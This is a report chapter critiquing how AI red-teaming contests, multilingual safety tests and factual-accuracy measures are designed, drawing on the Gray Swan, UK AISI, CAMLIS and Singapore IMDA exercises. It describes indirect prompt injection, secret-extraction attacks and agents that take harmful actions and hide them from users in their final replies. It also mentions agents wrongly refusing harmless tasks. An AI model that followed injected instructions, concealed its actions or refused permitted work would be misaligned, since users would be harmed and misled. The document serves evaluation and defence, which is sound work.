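The ARIA qualifier was open to any adult living in the United States. The organisers particularly invited ethicists, lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers and security specialists, because they wanted people who would notice different things.

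Enrolment figures can exaggerate how many people contribute. The qualifier enrolled 457 people, but the data behind NIST's published example scores came from 51 red teamers. The two figures may not cover the same set of tests, so the gap does not prove that most people dropped out. An organiser could make participation clearer by publishing how many people submitted at least one attack and what share of the successful attacks came from the ten most active participants.

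In the late-2025 contest, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified a family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This is a good argument for open enrolment, since Gray Swan might never have thought of hiring that person. But the results also depended partly on luck, because several models might have looked safer than they were if that participant had not entered.

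The CAMLIS organisers used the qualifier to find skilled people. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* reported that participants had to identify as many violations as possible, and that those who passed would be invited to the in-person event. Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers chose the team from the 30 highest scorers. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* counts around 40 participants, perhaps because it included other attendees.

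Selecting high scorers produces a team that is good at provoking many failures, in this case from chatbots that talk about sitcoms, meals and travel. That skill probably carries over to other chatbots, but it doesn't replace subject knowledge. A contest on GOV.UK Chat's tax answers, for example, would need some tax advisers as well as skilled attackers.

### Which systems to expose, and whether to hide their names

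At CAMLIS, the owners of the systems applied to take part. The Decoder lists Meta's Llama model, a modelling platform from Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. Axios described the owners as donating access, and they had to be willing to let people test their systems for a variety of problems. A company that expected embarrassing results could choose not to apply, so the results of this kind of contest are weak evidence about the wider market. A government department could get more representative results by requiring every bidder for a contract to enter its product in the red-teaming contest.

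Hiding the systems' names keeps people from concentrating on a famous model or one they dislike. In the late-2025 contest, the interface gave each model a different random name for each participant, then listed the names alphabetically. The default choice was the first on the list, so it was effectively random too. In the UK AISI contest, participants who tried to identify the models risked disqualification.

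This worked fairly well in late 2025, when most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, but the number of attempts varied. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest attack success rate at 8.5%, received about 19,600 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest at 0.5%, received about 12,000. Participants could switch between models, and some probably stayed with models they were succeeding against. An organiser who wants equal effort could assign models to participants.

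Systems that join a contest late are tested under different conditions. OpenAI's o3 entered the UK AISI contest near the end, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* cautions that this may have inflated its attack success rate. By then, participants had spent weeks refining their attacks on other models. In the late-2025 contest, GPT-5.1 joined for the second of the two main waves, so its rate covers only that period.

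Three of the 13 models could not process images, so they skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in those scenarios, with an attack success rate of 16.2%. Without them it would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin. An organiser should also publish a ranking based only on the scenarios that every model attempted.

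The organisers of the late-2025 contest also asked vendors to turn off any filters they normally run alongside their models. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but someone choosing a product would want to know how well it resists attack with its filters on. The CAMLIS event came closer to testing this because some of its targets were finished products.

### What to tell the red teamers

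In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much the wording of instructions changes what red-teaming finds. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated attacks. Some instructions were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly. Others were hundreds of words long, or defined each category of harm and gave criteria for recognising it. The review identified 13 ways in which exercises differ, including the expertise required, the time allowed and the actions forbidden.

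They then ran an experiment in which AI agents did the attacking:

1. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human red teamers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI.
2. An AI model rewrote each set to focus on physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail. This produced 45 sets (5 × 3 × 3).
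3. An AI attacker followed each set until it had produced 100 attacks, and refined them automatically. The researchers tried the attacks on five models, for a total of 22,500.
4. Another AI model judged the responses. Some attempts failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 valid results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of the target behaviour | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
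| Explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |

The effect of detail depended on the type of harm. More detail steadily lowered the success rate for physical harm, from 14.6% to 12.5%, and for harm to autonomy, from 19.2% to 15.3%. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the medium level and then rose to 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm causes a well-guarded model to refuse, while a vaguer request may not.

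The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of a successful attack almost as much as the choice of model. Changing the harm shifted those odds by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model. A contest that finds few failures may therefore have tested a robust system, or may have directed participants towards harms that were harder to elicit.

The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than the 20,812 results might suggest, because they rest on only five original instructions. Judging from the published averages, two of the five gave examples and two gave definitions. The researchers compared instructions that already had these features with ones that didn't, rather than adding or removing them, so other differences between the instructions may have affected the attacks. The estimate for definitions is also the least certain statistically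 (p = 0.042). The main patterns did recur when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced model as attacker and as target.

We also don't know whether people would respond in the same way. The paper suggests that a formal definition of harm may trigger refusals, whereas an example gives the attacker a pattern to follow. A human volunteer is unlikely to refuse to continue after reading a definition of psychological harm. People may well copy examples, but in a contest that could produce many versions of the same attack when the organiser wants variety.

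The study is not a good reason to leave definitions out. An organiser wants to find real failures, and a higher success rate is of little use if participants and judges disagree about what a failure is. A better course is to keep the definitions, give examples to a random half of the participants and compare what the two halves find. This would test the effect on people and require almost no extra resources.

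Feffer and colleagues also want organisers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them where the full text could help attackers. They consider a success rate uninterpretable without the instructions. This slightly overstates the problem, but two contests with different instructions are hard to compare.

Organisers also decide how much to tell participants about the target. In late 2025, participants saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which harmful action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to guess much of this, which is one reason success rates in contests do not measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

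### How long to run the contest

A 50-minute turn at DEF CON gave a visitor time to try a few ideas, while participants in the UK AISI contest averaged about 900 attempts each over 30 days.

The late-2025 results suggest that long contests find things that short ones miss. For several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, successes began to accumulate faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be when participants discovered effective strategies and started to reuse them. An exercise that stopped after 1,000 attempts per model would have ended before this increase.

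Successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the contest closed after three weeks, so another week would probably have produced many more. The total number of successes therefore depends heavily on the closing date, and an organiser should publish that total alongside the number of attempts.

The UK AISI contest released new scenarios in four waves, about a week apart. This gave latecomers a chance to win something and kept regulars interested. Attackers were also more practised by the final wave, so a higher success rate in that wave would not prove that its scenarios were easier.

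### What counts as a success

In the late-2025 contest, an attack generally had to pass two tests. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge checked whether the agent's final reply concealed it from the user. Nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of these tests.

The concealment rule nearly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's published rate. The model took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also satisfied the AI judge, which gives the published 8.5% (0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085). Concealment is worth studying because users often read only the final reply, but a user still loses money if an agent openly sends a payment to a thief.

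The choice of denominator matters even more. Participants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues sensibly used attempts as the denominator, since people mostly submit attacks they expect to pass.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall attack success rate of 12.7% for the UK AISI contest, measured per user session. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. Most of the apparent fourfold improvement in agents' resistance to attack within a year, from 12.7% to the later contest's 3.2%, comes from changing the denominator from sessions to attempts.

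The attack success rate also depends on the mix of attacks. The UK AISI contest allowed both direct attacks and indirect prompt injection. In a direct attack, the participant talks to the agent. In an indirect one, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The late-2025 contest used only indirect attacks.

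An organiser can also count the scenarios in which a system failed at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts, but those failures occurred in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. This count is more useful than the failure rate to a developer deciding what to repair.

Judging 1.8 million attempts by hand would be impractical. In the UK AISI contest, a panel of AI judges gave instant verdicts, and participants could appeal to government experts. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the contest rules page, lists judges from the British and American institutes. But Gray Swan (2025) announced the American institute as a co-judge only on 2 April, four days before the contest closed.

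Participants have no reason to appeal when the AI judges wrongly accept an attack, so appeals correct only wrongful rejections and can only raise the number of successes. An organiser can balance this by having experts check a random sample of accepted attacks. Instant verdicts carry a related risk, because participants can learn what satisfies the judges as well as what defeats the agent.

### What to reward

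The UK AISI contest offered $171,800 in prizes:

| Prize | Amount | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards for the most successes | $86,000 | Breaking as many combinations of model and scenario as possible |
| Pools shared out by number of successes | $45,000 | The same, including for people with no chance of a top place |
| Bounties for the first person to break a model in every scenario of a wave | $25,800 | Speed, and persistence with the hardest scenarios |
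| Harmless requests that an agent wrongly refused | $10,000 | Looking for excessive caution |
| First success by a newcomer | $5,000 | Taking part |

About three-quarters of the prize money depended on the number of successes, and a success against the weakest model counted as much as one against the strongest, so contestants had reason to start with easy targets and reuse whatever worked. Gray Swan limited this by counting only one success per person for each combination of model and scenario. This stopped people from collecting repeatedly for the same failure, but they could still use the same method on other models, and hundreds of people could earn credit for the same weakness.

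Ties went to the faster participant. Rewarding speed makes a contest exciting, but it favours familiar methods over unfamiliar ones that may take days to work out. The $300 bounties rewarded speed in a better way, because participants had to break the hardest scenarios in the wave as well as the easiest to claim one.

Results from the late-2025 contest show why successful attacks on strong models deserve more prize money. After the contest ended, Dziemian and colleagues tried a selection of successful attacks on the other models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A successful attack on a strong model therefore tends to reveal a weakness that many systems share.

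One remedy is to set aside a fixed sum for each combination of model and scenario and divide it among everyone who succeeds. If the sum were $40, the only person to succeed would earn $40, while 100 people who found the same easy failure would get 40 cents each. Beginners would earn less, so the organiser might want to keep a separate prize for them.

The $10,000 for wrongful refusals was only 6% of the total, but it was a valuable addition for the same reason that ARIA's guardrails covered withheld content as well as leaks.

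Rewards also affect who takes part. The ten people with the most successes were eligible for fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, which probably appealed most to people who wanted a career in AI security. The rules also banned automated tools, which was fair to people without programming skills. But criminals can automate their attacks, so the results may understate what they could do.

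### Whether crowds find what experts miss

Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own red team is unlikely to cover the full range of possible harms. Its members may be too similar, know too much about what they are testing, and rely on the company's list of harms. A public contest can draw on a whole country's knowledge of how people use AI and what they find harmful.

Majumdar and colleagues are wary of red-teaming that collects clever "gotcha" failures. They consider it performative unless the organisation tracks the problems, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks the fixes. They also note that researchers have not agreed on the scope, structure or criteria of red-teaming.

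The Gray Swan contests had dozens of defined scenarios with written criteria for success, so the charge of poor structure does not fit them. But that structure limited what the crowd could find. Participants in late 2025 knew which harmful action they had to cause, so they could discover new ways to produce a known failure but not new kinds of failure. Kennedy and colleagues favour crowds largely because they can find new kinds of failure, and these contests provide little evidence about that.

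A direct test would give an expert team and an open group the same systems and number of hours, then compare the failures that only one of them found. Kennedy and colleagues report no such comparison. The organiser of a structured contest could also add an open category, in which participants describe harms that the scenarios left out and experts judge whether those harms are serious.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes a different and stronger case for contests. Attackers keep inventing new methods and adapting them to their targets, so a fixed test soon goes out of date, while contest participants adapt as attackers do. The spread of one participant's method across nine models is good evidence for this.

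CAISI also thinks contests can help users compare the risks of different models. The large differences are probably reliable, but the exact order is not. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked last in the contest, but when Dziemian and colleagues ran the same 2,679 successful attacks on it, Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, it failed least often of the three, at 45%, compared with 53% and 51% for the other two. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model both times.

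Anthropic proposed the late-2025 contest, made suggestions about its design and had staff among the paper's authors. Its models also did best. Hidden names and automated judging make favouritism an unlikely explanation for a gap as wide as 0.5% to 8.5%. However, Gray Swan gave the full data only to UK AISI and CAISI, so other researchers cannot check the whole analysis. A short independent reanalysis by either institute would help.

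The CAMLIS event best supports the charge that contests can be for show. According to The Decoder, citing WIRED, participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, and the organisers completed a report that was never published. Several people familiar with the matter said it was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too.

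Company representatives attended the event, so the systems' owners may have learned enough to fix them. But outsiders cannot tell how serious the 139 failures were, or how many were variations on one another. Participants also assessed whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful for red-teaming, and reportedly found some categories too vague. The details could have helped other organisations that use the list. A public body can reduce the risk of findings going unpublished again by setting a publication date in the contest rules, before anyone knows the results.

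Gray Swan has made its late-2025 contest a recurring event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in 2026, the latest in August. It also describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for indirect attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Its results should reveal more about finished products than those of the earlier contests, which tested models with their filters off. The report calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date, but Reflection is one of the contest's sponsors.

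## Testing in several languages

A red-teaming contest in English gives little evidence about how the same system behaves in Thai or Swahili. Singapore's government has tried to fill this gap with two contests for red teamers from across Asia, and an international network of AI institutes has run the same tests in as many as ten languages. Their results suggest that safeguards are often weaker outside English. The size of the difference is hard to determine because changing the language of a test can also change the translators, the judges and even the model.

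### Why English results may not carry over

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but mostly in English. According to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, safety training rarely covers other languages, and then only a few widely used ones. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so weaknesses in the rest are likely to go unnoticed. The application around the model can also fail. For example, a filter that searches for English words will miss their Khmer equivalents.

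Ordinary answers are also less reliable in some languages. The Associated Press article *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* reports a warning that if a pregnant Malawian woman said her water had broken, a model could translate this as "thrown away water". An assessor who read only the English would not realise that she was about to give birth.

An English test translated into another language can miss harms that are specific to one country. AIM Intelligence (2026), a company that sells AI safety products, gives the example of fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean arrangement in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit. A translated list of American frauds would leave it out. The intended use also matters. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) argues that assessors of a Tagalog service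 for reproductive health should ask it about reproductive health, taking into account the social barriers that Filipino women face, instead of testing its Tagalog in general.

In February 2026, AI developers voluntarily committed in New Delhi to testing their models in several languages. A company could probably meet that commitment with a few hundred machine-translated prompts, but a useful test requires local partners who can recruit the right people, native speakers to check the translations and judge the answers, and a definition of harm that makes sense in the country where the test is run.

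### Singapore's 2024 challenge on cultural bias

In November 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries, brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models. It worked with Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that also helped run the ARIA qualifier. Most of the experts specialised in language, culture or society, and an institute in each country helped find them. Japan's six participants came from five organisations (University of Tokyo, 2024), which made them less likely to share blind spots.

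The experts began by defining bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) explains that they attended two online workshops, contributed at least ten examples each and voted on the kinds of bias that concerned them most. They started from a list designed for the United States. India's experts put caste first, although it was not on that list. Vietnam's experts chose age, but pointed out that people there tend to respect the old and look down on the young, so a translated American question about age might have tested for the wrong prejudice.

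IMDA told the red teamers to behave like ordinary users and avoid tricks. They earned three points for getting a biased answer with one question but only one point if it took three questions, because IMDA wanted short exchanges that it could later turn into a standard test. The red teamers succeeded 1,335 times, using just one question in 86.1% of those cases. Questions that invited a flattering stereotype worked especially well.

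A response counted as a success if a red teamer flagged it and an annotator agreed that it was biased. Annotators confirmed bias in 408 of 829 flagged responses in English (49.2%) and 927 of 1,380 in the regional languages (67.2%). IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker in the regional languages, but warns that other factors may have affected the result.

The warning deserves more weight than the percentages. They leave out every response that nobody flagged, so they measure how often annotators agreed with red teamers, not how often the models were biased. People affiliated with IMDA judged the English responses, while an annotator from each country judged the regional ones. A Singaporean might well miss a slight against people from one Korean province that a Korean would notice, so the acceptance rates could differ even if the models behaved identically in both languages.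 The regional round also came second, and participants could reuse their English prompts. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* adds that participants from some countries found it easier to get harmful responses in English.

IMDA and Humane Intelligence gave each country three of the four models, based on the languages that the developers officially supported. For two of the models, however, they had checked the language support of a different version from the one they tested.

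Some disputed answers show how much local knowledge the judges needed. One Thai red teamer gave a model a false and insulting meaning for an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. To spot the mistake, a judge had to know that Thais often use the idiom for a clever or experienced person. Even then, it is debatable whether the answer showed bias or only a lack of knowledge and too much readiness to agree with the user. In another case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. The red teamer objected that the suggestions were too narrow, but IMDA thought they might be reasonable, since many Indians look for a partner from their own region.

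Other prompts forced the model to choose between two groups. IMDA suspected that a model might pick whichever group was named first, in which case its answer would not reveal a prejudice. Asking again with the groups in reverse order would be an easy way to check.

Kennedy and colleagues, who include organisers of the challenge, say its method is easy to adopt elsewhere. That is plausible for the workshops, but less so for the annotation, which IMDA found the hardest part of the project. Suitable annotators were difficult to find and train, and several per language would have been better than one. A country that copies the method should probably budget for annotators before it invites red teamers.

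### The same seven tasks in two languages

IMDA's second challenge, in January 2026, tested whether applications would reveal information they were supposed to protect. Each simulated application held a hidden string of characters, different for every red teamer. Anyone who submitted the right string had clearly succeeded, which avoided most arguments about what counts as harm.

IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) counts more than 80 red teamers from 14 countries. However, each country's partner institute was to nominate five people, and the acknowledgements list only 68 names. The red teamers had three hours, in two equal parts, for seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language. The targets included a simple chatbot with a secret phrase, a shopping assistant for a vending machine and a system for processing invoices. Every red teamer solved at least one task in each language,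 but only six solved them all.

The report sorts the attacks into four categories and gives the attack success rate for each:

| Category of attack | English | Regional languages | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic asymmetry: the system recognises the purpose of a request less well in some languages or dialects | 48.15% | 58.90% | +10.75 |
| Token sensitivity: the attack exploits the way a model breaks text into small units, called tokens | 21.59% | 52.54% | +30.95 |
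| Social and cultural bypasses: the attack relies on politeness, authority or local custom | 37.56% | 26.26% | −11.30 |
| Instructional displacement: the attacker presents the request as part of another task | 46.28% | 47.25% | +0.97 |

IMDA concludes that the regional applications were more vulnerable to most kinds of attack. Three of the four rates were higher in the regional languages than in English, but one of them by less than a percentage point. The simple average of the four rates is 38.4% in English and 46.2% in the regional languages. Nearly all of that difference comes from token sensitivity, without which the averages are 44.0% and 44.1%. The evidence for a general weakness outside English is therefore weaker than IMDA's conclusion suggests.

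IMDA also describes the English results generously. It writes that applications "consistently prioritised internal safety guardrails" over instructional displacement, even though 46.28% of instructional displacement attacks succeeded.

The report does not explain why social and cultural bypasses fell. Perhaps an appeal to local custom works only if the model has learned about the custom. Singaporean red teamers reported more success with colloquial than formal Malay, while a Japanese participant reported success with very formal Japanese. Rates for each country would have been more informative than a single regional average.

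### What the 2026 figures support

The figures are good evidence that people can extract secrets from weakly protected applications in many languages, but much weaker evidence that the language itself affected the results.

The same red teamers attempted the same tasks in both parts, and solving a task once makes it easier to solve again. IMDA lists the English part first but does not state which part they did first. If they started with English, practice probably raised the regional rates, and the true effect of language is smaller than it appears in the table. If they started with the regional part, practice probably raised the English rates, and the true effect is larger.

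IMDA assigned each country either Google's Gemma 3 or SEA-LION, a model from the national programme AI Singapore whose full name suggests it is also based on Gemma. The report does not list which country used which model, so a difference between the Khmer and Korean results could come from the models rather than the languages. It is also unclear whether each country used its assigned model for the English tasks. If not, differences between the English and regional-language results could also come from a change of model.

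Counting success per attempt also lets one persistent participant pull down the rate for a whole language. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a summary of its first observations, describes a participant who needed over an hour and 58 techniques to extract a secret in English, but only one technique in Khmer. Counted by tasks solved, this person did equally well in both languages, but the success rate per attempt was 1.7% (1/58) in English and 100% in Khmer. The extra effort needed in English is still useful to know about.

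The example is also weaker evidence than it appears. The full report states that the participant asked the same question in both languages, whereas the earlier summary describes a simple question in Khmer and a much more elaborate argument in English. The full report also shows the Khmer question failing once and succeeding once against the same application, with only the hidden string changed, so a success at the first attempt may have been partly luck.

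The averages may not be comparable either. The regional rates are averages of the countries' rates, but the report does not say whether the English rates were calculated the same way. If red teamers from one country succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and those from another in 38 of 190, the average of the two countries' rates would be 55%, but the success rate for all 200 attempts would be 23.5%. IMDA did not publish the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot recalculate the rates or estimate their uncertainty.

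Translation may have weakened some applications. IMDA translated the tasks by machine and had the partner institutes review them. If the translated rule about keeping a secret was less strict than the original, the regional application was easier to attack, regardless of how well the model handled the language. The prizes also differed, because red teamers competed against everyone in English but only against people from their own country in the regional language.

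### A design that would isolate the effect of language

A better experiment would keep everything except the language the same, or vary it in a balanced way. Every country would test the same version of the same model. The organiser would prepare eight tasks and divide them into two sets of similar difficulty, so that nobody had to solve the same task twice. Each country would send eight people, and the organiser would assign two of them at random to each of these groups:

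| Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A in English | Set B in the regional language |
| 2 | Set B in English | Set A in the regional language |
| 3 | Set A in the regional language | Set B in English |
| 4 | Set B in the regional language | Set A in English |

This arrangement cancels out the effect of practice, as long as practice helps equally whichever language comes first. Suppose practice adds 10 percentage points to the success rate in the second round and the regional language adds 5. Groups 1 and 2 would do 15 points better in the regional language. Groups 3 and 4 would do 5 points worse in it, because their practice helped them in English. The average of +15 and −5 is +5, the true effect of the language.

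With 14 countries, the experiment would need 112 people, not many more than IMDA says it recruited. The main result should be the share of tasks each person solved in the time allowed, with the number of attempts reported separately. Native speakers should check that the rules in each application are equally strict in both languages.

The organiser could then use software to rerun a sample of successful and failed attacks in both English and the regional language. Native speakers would translate each attack into the other language, keeping the tone as close as possible. The software would send each version to the same application 20 times. Using the same attacks in both languages would remove differences in the attackers' skill, and repeating them would show how much of the result was luck. Some attacks depend on a pun or a form of address that has no equivalent in the other language, so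 the rerun could supplement the contest but not replace it.

### Joint tests by the AI institutes

Government AI institutes run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its multilingual tests have used fixed sets of prompts and tasks. Every system gets roughly the same questions, which makes languages easier to compare than in a contest. Singapore's institute led the multilingual work, and institutes from countries including Japan, France, Kenya and South Korea supplied translators and annotators.

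| | Second joint test | Third joint test |
|---|---|---|
| What the institutes tested | Chat responses from two models | Two models acting as agents with simulated tools |
| Languages | English and nine others | English and eight others |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Subjects | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
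| Automated judges | One | Two |

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards in the second test were generally slightly weaker outside English, including in major languages such as Mandarin and Japanese. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest in protecting intellectual property.

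A well-translated prompt could still be a poor test. For example, English names in a Telugu prompt could make it a test of mixed language. Judging the responses was also difficult. In Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which speakers might find impolite, so a judge looking for a clear "no" could miss some refusals. In Malay, Swahili and several other languages, models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions, so a judge who read only the warning would have called the response safe.

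The third test, which had a separate strand on cyberattacks, gave the agents tasks such as handling files containing private data. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that the larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The agents did slightly better in English overall, but only because of the larger model. Each result came from a single run of 156 tasks, so a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, enough to account for many of the differences between languages.

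A low pass rate also may not mean that an agent did something harmful. Agents failed harmless tasks if they refused them or could not use the tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. The pass rate was also a share of all tasks, including those that annotators considered impossible to assess. Translation errors can therefore make a language look less safe. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working and the agent could fail the task. Future tests should report harmful actions, unnecessary refusals and technical failures separately.

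Human annotators and the automated judges often disagreed about whether an agent had passed. Disagreement ranged from 15% to 36% of tasks for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other, whose developer claims support only for English. It was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The automated judges were usually more lenient than people, though in Mandarin both judges were stricter.

Such errors can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose an agent passes 40% of tasks in both English and Telugu, but an automated judge wrongly passes one in ten of the failures in English and three in ten in Telugu. The measured pass rates would be 46% for English and 58% for Telugu, so the agent would seem safer in Telugu only because the judge is less accurate there. An assessor who relies on an automated judge therefore needs native speakers to check a sample of its verdicts in every language, even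 if the judge has done well in English.

The network published its third test in July 2025, around the time of its Vancouver meeting (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and this still appears to be the latest. By the time the members met in Seoul a year later, they had completed their first guidance on best practice for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its main subjects as setting objectives, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping track of results. Translation and native-speaking judges are not among them, although the network has learned more about both than almost anyone else. The members plan to work next on further guidance, particularly for agents, which would be a good place to include these two subjects.

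## Measuring how often answers are false

To show that an answer is false, an assessor has to compare it with something, such as a correct answer written in advance, the source the system cites, the system's answer when asked again, or the confidence it stated. Each comparison catches errors that the others miss. Two reasonable formulas for scoring the same answers can also rank different systems first.

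### Questions with known answers

The simplest method works like a school examination:

1. The assessor collects questions that represent the intended use.
2. A specialist writes the correct answer to each, with its source and the date on which it was correct.
3. The system answers every question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.
4. A marker who does not know which system produced an answer records it as right, wrong or an abstention.

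If C answers are right, W are wrong and A are abstentions, the two basic measures are:

accuracy = C / (C + W + A)

accuracy among attempted answers = C / (C + W)

The result is reliable only if the questions are well chosen. Some correct answers go out of date, such as the death toll of a recent earthquake. An unbalanced mix of answers can also make the result misleading. Adel and colleagues point out that most collections of email contain far more legitimate messages than spam, so a filter trained on them gets few examples of spam. Similarly, if the correct answer to 90 of 100 tax questions is "no tax is due", a chatbot that always gives that answer will score 90% but mislead everyone who owes money.

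The answer key may also be wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, contained errors. Leading models already score around 90% on it, which leaves little room to distinguish between them. A two-point difference between them may reflect the faulty questions more than the models' knowledge. Leaked questions can also inflate scores.

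Ordinary factual questions also miss cases where a system treats something that doesn't exist as real. *Volgens AI vormen D66 en GL een partij*, an article on the Dutch opinion site Joop that quotes other news outlets, describes Keus.nl, an AI-generated voting aid for the 2026 municipal elections. It asked people in Gouda about managing the dunes, although the town is well inland, and could match them with a local party that did not exist. Its maker withdrew it after people had consulted it 70,000 times. An assessor can test for this by including questions with a false premise that the system should correct.

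### Whether an abstention is a failure

Suppose that two systems answer the same 100 questions. System A always answers, while system B abstains when it is unsure.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | 70% | 86% |
| Score with one point off for each error | 40 | 50 |

A does better on accuracy, and B does better on the other two measures. Their underlying knowledge may be the same. If B had to answer the remaining 30 questions and got ten of them right, it would finish with 70 right and 30 wrong, exactly like A. The original difference would then be due entirely to B declining to answer when it was unsure.

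Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a right answer be worth one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer cost k points:

score = C − kW

A then scores 70 − 30k and B scores 60 − 10k. The scores are equal when k is 0.5. A is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good, and B is better if it does more.

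A civil servant who wants ideas for where to look in the official guidance, and will check everything, might reasonably choose A, since a wrong suggestion wastes a minute or two. Someone about to give away a house should prefer B, since a false assurance could cost thousands of pounds, while an abstention would only mean phoning a tax adviser. The organisation that runs the chatbot may also have to pay for a false answer. ID.nl's *Chatbots bij de klantenservice* reports that a Canadian tribunal awarded 650 Canadian dollars to an Air Canada customer after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount once he had flown.

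But abstentions can take up the user's time. If we deduct 0.2 points for each one, B's score falls by six points, and the penalty for a wrong answer must be at least 0.8 points before B scores higher. The deduction for abstaining would be larger for someone who has no adviser to phone.

By the same arithmetic, a system with a probability p of being right gains p points on average by answering and loses k(1 − p), so it should answer only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 90% when k is 9. Plain accuracy sets k at zero, which makes any guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that tests scored this way encourage developers to build models that guess. They recommend stating the penalty in the instructions so that a system can decide when to abstain.

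The published figures for GOV.UK Chat show why an assessor should report abstentions alongside accuracy. GDS says that the chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions and that 90% of the answers it gives are accurate. If both figures apply to the same mix of questions, then out of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

GDS could raise the chatbot's 90% accuracy without improving any answers, by having it decline more questions. If it declined ten more, four of which it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the questions it attempted would rise to about 94%, but six people would no longer get a correct answer. That may be worthwhile for questions about capital gains tax but not for questions about the date of the next bank holiday.

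### Splitting a long answer into claims

Right and wrong are too crude for an answer of several paragraphs, which can contain a dozen true statements and one serious mistake. The usual remedy is to check it piece by piece:

1. Split the answer into short claims, each of which makes one statement and can stand alone. "It must be paid within 60 days" becomes "Capital gains tax on the house must be paid within 60 days".
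2. Remove greetings, advice and opinions, which have no truth value to check.
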